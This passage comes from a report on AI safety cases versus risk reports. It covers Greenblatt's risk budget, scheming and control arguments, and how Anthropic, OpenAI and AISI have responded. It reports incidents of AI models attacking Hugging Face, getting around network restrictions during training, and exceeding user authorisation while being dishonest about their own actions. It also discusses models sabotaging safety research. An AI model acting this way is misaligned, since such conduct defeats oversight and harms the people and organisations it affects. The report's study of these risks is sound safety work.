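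They also expect developers to argue towards the conclusion they want. To counter this, they propose appointing challengers to find defeaters, first within the team, then elsewhere in the company and finally outside it. They compare this to a trial, in which the prosecution's bias offsets the defence's. In one example they cite, outside reviewers found that a missile defence system was vulnerable to accidental launch. One person involved attributed this partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

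Clymer and colleagues had a similar aim when they recommended a separate "risk case". Feakins and colleagues object to that format because the Ministry of Defence had considered and rejected it, and because its inventors meant it to replace safety cases. The challengers proposed by Barrett, Fox and colleagues avoid this objection because they work on the safety case itself. AISI's plan to red-team sketches was similar, but its staff had helped to write many of the sketches, so it would still need outside reviewers.

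## How AI safety researchers judged it and what developers did

The York engineers want AI developers to write better safety cases, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubts that developers will write adequate ones for the most capable AI. In January 2025 he gave frontier AI companies less than a 20% chance of making high-assurance safety cases if they build AI that outperforms top human experts within four years. Such a case has to show, in a form others can audit, that the chance of catastrophe is very low.

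Greenblatt was writing about companies and safety cases in general and does not assess AISI's programme. In a footnote, he lists AISI's Geoffrey Irving among three experts whose risk estimates could serve as a reference point.

### A budget of 0.25%

Greenblatt suggests defining "very low" as less than a 0.25% existential risk imposed by a company over its whole lifetime. This is his guess at what most people would find roughly acceptable if there were no outside pressure to move quickly. He compares it with ordinary mortality because delaying useful AI may also lead to deaths. About 0.7% of people die each year, as do about 0.2% of people under 50 in developed countries. He is sympathetic to a limit of 1%. He thinks the whole industry should ideally share one limit, since ten companies that each imposed a 0.25% risk would together impose a risk of about 2.5%.

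To stay within the budget, a company would have to deal with theft of its models, misalignment, and people who use AI to seize power. Greenblatt thinks dealing with theft would very likely require the highest security level defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) are safe even from the top-priority operations of the most capable states. He expects no company to reach that level within four years.

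On misalignment he concentrates on scheming, which he considers the hardest part to rule out. Suppose that the model's architecture, experiments on deliberately misaligned models and the model's own behaviour all pointed towards safety. Greenblatt gives evidence that favourable about a 15% chance of turning up, and says it might bring his estimate of scheming down to around 3%. The company would still be at twelve times the limit. He writes that it would need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of 13:1, meaning evidence 13 times as probable if the system is safe as if it is not. (The odds go from about 1 in 32 to 1 in 399, so the exact ratio is nearer 12.3.)

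A control argument, like those in Griffin's sketches, might supply the missing factor. Greenblatt finds control promising, but he sees a 40% chance that a tenfold reduction is out of reach without making the company uncompetitive, and a 25% chance that even a fourfold one is. A tenfold reduction would only bring 3% down to 0.3%. If his figures are independent, the chance of reaching even 0.3% is 15% times 60%, or 9%, before considering security.

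These are one person's estimates, and he expects any estimate of scheming to depend heavily on the estimator's prior beliefs. The calculation also assumes that every scheming model that escapes control causes a catastrophe. If only one in three did, the company would need a fourfold reduction instead of a twelvefold one. But the calculation allots the whole 0.25% to scheming and leaves nothing for theft or seizures of power.

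Greenblatt also points out that a system can have a good chance of being safe without its developer knowing whether it is. There might be an 80% chance that scheming never becomes a problem, but the developer might have no way to tell which outcome it faces. A safety case needs evidence that distinguishes the two.

Greenblatt considers whether earlier AI systems could do the missing research. In his optimistic scenario, the company has one year with AI that triples the pace of research and another with AI that multiplies it by ten. He assumes that delays and other obstacles waste half the benefit. The company gains about six extra years of research, about five of them from the tenfold systems. It would then need a safety case for those systems too, because they might sabotage the safety research they were doing.

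### Would a company stop?

A company that cannot make its safety case could pause until it can. Greenblatt thinks the pause would have to last many years, and that the company would lose its place at the frontier unless governments or an agreement imposed the same pause on its competitors. He considers strong government action unlikely if progress is fast.

He would not always want a company to pause, either. A relatively responsible company could use its best models to reduce the risk from others, and would lose that ability if it paused. He expects company leaders to agree, since they will usually think better of their own company than he does. Less responsible leaders can make the same argument, so it gives almost everyone a reason to continue.

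Greenblatt allows that some companies would probably hold back if somebody caught a model acting on seriously misaligned aims, and that some might stop if their own leaders put the risk above 50%. He doubts that a 5% annual risk would be enough. Looser safety cases, such as ones that allow a total risk of 5%, seem more feasible to him, but he expects them to have only a small effect on what companies do.

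This is why he prefers risk analysis. If development will continue whether or not the safety case succeeds, researchers should look for evidence that could change a decision, such as evidence of danger clear enough to persuade outsiders or a comparison that shows which safety technique works best. He worries about researchers who build tests that would support a safety case if the model passed but would change nobody's actions if it failed.

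### Risk reports and the burden of proof

In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Greenblatt develops the alternative, a report that collects the significant evidence about catastrophic risk at a company. It would include misaligned behaviour, security incidents, broken commitments, interviews with staff, and risks that the company lacks the evidence to rule out. It need not include a verdict on the size of the risk. Outside experts with no financial conflict of interest would review the report, including whatever the company removed before publication. Ideally they would also write it, working inside the company with an employee's access.

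Greenblatt's main worry about safety cases is that someone asked to argue that a model is safe will tend to look for reasons why it is. This effect is worse if the company would go ahead anyway, because the document then serves only to make the company look good. He concedes that managers could also press the writers of a risk report to play down their concerns, but those writers are at least told to set out the strongest arguments on both sides.

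A safety case assumes that a system is unsafe until the developer argues convincingly otherwise, a feature that Buhl and colleagues value and that a risk report lacks. If there is too little evidence, a safety case fails, but a developer writing a risk report might state only that nobody has found a compelling sign of danger, and readers could take that as permission to proceed. The developer also controls much of the evidence and can choose not to look for more.

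Greenblatt raises this objection himself and agrees that the burden of proof belongs with developers. But he predicts that emphasising safety cases will produce bad ones, and that the complaint "that safety case was poorly done" will not alarm anyone enough to stop a company. He would prefer developers to say openly when they can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety. He also suggests they could include a safety case in the risk report, where others would criticise it. This would keep most of what Buhl and colleagues want, provided somebody acts on the criticism.

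Buhl and colleagues also argue that safety cases are flexible. Tests prescribed by a regulator may be obsolete within a year, but a developer writing a safety case can choose the methods that suit its system. They concede that fixed rules are easier to enforce and cheaper to follow. A safety case should also explain why following the company's safety policy keeps the risk acceptable, for instance why the capability thresholds are in the right place, rather than only confirm that the company followed the policy. Greenblatt, who calls current policies extremely weak and vague, likewise has reason to think that checking compliance is not enough.

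### Clearer thinking or biased thinking

Joshua Clymer expects most of the value of safety cases to come from clearer thinking, as he wrote in emailed answers that Jan Wehner published on 11 January 2026 in a survey of researchers. Clymer was worried that one copy of a model could turn the others. Working out how a safety case would handle this led him to the idea of using a varied set of models whose faults are unlikely to coincide, a remedy few people were studying.

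Clymer and Greenblatt expect opposite effects from writing a safety case, and both rely only on experience and judgement. Both could be right, because they have different writers in mind. Clymer describes a researcher looking for problems, while Greenblatt describes employees whose company intends to continue regardless of what they write. AISI's staff are closer to Clymer's researcher because they have no model to sell. Greenblatt also thinks an organisation could reasonably use safety cases to direct its own safety work, which is close to how AISI uses its sketches.

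Clymer thinks risk reports are a better near-term policy than safety cases, because safety cases take more work and set stricter conditions on development. In the United States he would avoid the term "safety case" altogether, since people there associate it with slow nuclear licensing and European regulation. He believes companies could already write comprehensive safety cases, but that publishing them is more work than it is worth. For most people who want to help, he recommends ordinary alignment or control research at an AI company.

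Clymer thinks a developer could become more than 90% confident that a superintelligent system is safe, or perhaps 95% with a couple of years of careful research. He extends the deference argument into a chain, in which each trusted system helps to build and vouch for a more capable successor. But 90% confidence leaves a risk of up to 10%, which is 40 times Greenblatt's limit, and 95% leaves up to 5%, which is 20 times the limit. Clymer agrees that this is less assurance than the situation calls for, and he does not expect companies to provide high assurance against extinction-level threats for at least five years.

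Others in Wehner's survey are similarly divided. An anonymous expert thought safety cases should probably be a large focus of AI governance, because developers want to release potentially unsafe systems and ought to justify doing so. Buck Shlegeris has a political objection in addition to his methodological one about adversaries. He thinks researchers spend too much time on scenarios in which companies are willing to accept costly safety measures. Wehner would like the law to require strong safety cases, but ended up sceptical that the AI safety community should put more work into them now. These judgements are all about safety cases in general, not about AISI.

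### Anthropic chooses risk reports

In January 2026, Wehner wrote that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both committed to making safety cases. A month later, Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles catastrophic risks, and dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Greenblatt had noted a year earlier that the policy already allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without them.

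Anthropic replaced the pledge with risk reports and a roadmap of planned safety work, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The reports will appear every three to six months and cover threats, evidence, countermeasures and the company's past decisions. Anthropic aims to be candid about the total risk, even when a model adds little to the danger that competitors' models already pose. thezvi calls the policy a plan of action and finds little in it that binds the company, because Anthropic can change the contents at any time.

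So Anthropic adopted the format Greenblatt preferred and gave up a promise he had never expected it to keep. But Greenblatt wanted independent reviewers at the key steps, and Anthropic says only that it will work towards a practice of seeking comprehensive public review.

The two formats can also overlap, since a report that argues that risk is very low and goes to outsiders for review is close to a safety case. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, an Anthropic researcher recalls that outside reviewers checked the company's report and wrote their own assessment. They disagreed with some details but accepted that Anthropic had shown the risk to be very low. The researcher says Anthropic has committed to "risk reports like this" for every later model that advances the frontier.

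### OpenAI turns to safety cases

OpenAI moved towards safety cases after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer, saying it wanted more evidence of alignment first. It also expanded its monitoring, which adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitors.

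On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wrote that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, so the requirement is weaker than the title suggests. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

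The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block a run if they do so too often. Developers should also repeatedly try to break out of their own test environments, and store records of what agents did in a form nobody can alter. The guidelines don't cover deployment, either inside the company or to the public, which is nearly the reverse of the gap the York engineers complained about.

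OpenAI's proposed guidelines call for several senior managers to review each safety case, with any one of them able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. The performance reviews of the managers responsible for training would also cover the safety case. Greenblatt feared that safety cases would have no consequences, but the veto means that one could lead to a run being stopped. However, the managers work for a company that loses money and time when a run stops, so his worry about biased judgement applies to them too. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi wrote that the guidelines might not be enough, but would be "miles ahead" of existing practice if OpenAI carried them out in full.

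By 18 November OpenAI was saying it had introduced safety cases. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says that a model needs a safety review to move from research to internal use, and another to move from there to release, and that its requirements slow releases. It cites GPT-6.1 Astra, which it held back. The model had done worse than its predecessor on tests of honesty about its own actions, and it tended to go beyond what users had authorised.

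### How the forecast has held up

OpenAI's pauses do little to contradict Greenblatt, who did not expect companies to stop on their own. He was talking about pauses of many years, and he expected companies to accept brief delays for safety. OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks. A second one, after a model in training got around the company's network restrictions on 20 September, lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Both pauses also followed incidents, which resembles the exception he made for models caught misbehaving.

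His description of the industry has dated more than his forecast. In January 2025 he wrote that few companies had officially said it might ever be good to slow down, and that basically none showed much public interest in coordinating. By late 2026 OpenAI was advertising its delays, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint standards body. OpenAI's leaders also proposed that companies should prove their safeguards adequate each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). That would put the burden of proof on developers, as Buhl and colleagues want. But the proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the thresholds. They would also be based partly on a measure of how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that companies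 would find it hard to compare their scores.

### The institute has no veto

AISI could not enforce such thresholds today. It studies and tests models, but it is not a regulator and cannot block a deployment. If a company sent it a clearly inadequate safety case, AISI could say so, but the company could still release the model.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, including AISI's testing of models before release. It defines accountability as an overseer's ability to see what the governed party does, demand a justification, and impose consequences if the justification is poor. Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of medical AI as strong on accountability, and the agency can order recalls and withdraw a product's authorisation. A good safety case would help AISI see what developers do and get a justification from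 them, but AISI would need legal powers to impose consequences.

The limitation matters less for the sketches, because AISI wrote them to guide research, but it would matter a good deal for any finished safety cases that follow. Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the developer writes the safety case, someone else reviews it, and a decision-maker receives both. AISI can act as the reviewer, but the developer remains the decision-maker.

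The general idea of safety cases has also reached international policy documents. The York engineers note that the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, both draw on the 2024 papers by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues. Neither paper came from AISI, and the citations do not commit any company to anything.

### Griffin's sketches

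There appears to be no published review of either of Griffin's sketches. This is partly because Greenblatt made his argument a year before they came out, and Wehner's survey appeared in the same month as the first sketch and before the second. The lack of reviews is therefore weak evidence about the sketches' quality.

The closest thing to an outside judgement is Greenblatt's doubt about control arguments in general. He expects developers to have trouble fully trusting the assumptions behind these arguments, especially if they rush the safeguards. The February sketch addresses part of that problem by stating its assumptions. A reviewer could start by asking which of them a company could check in time for a release.
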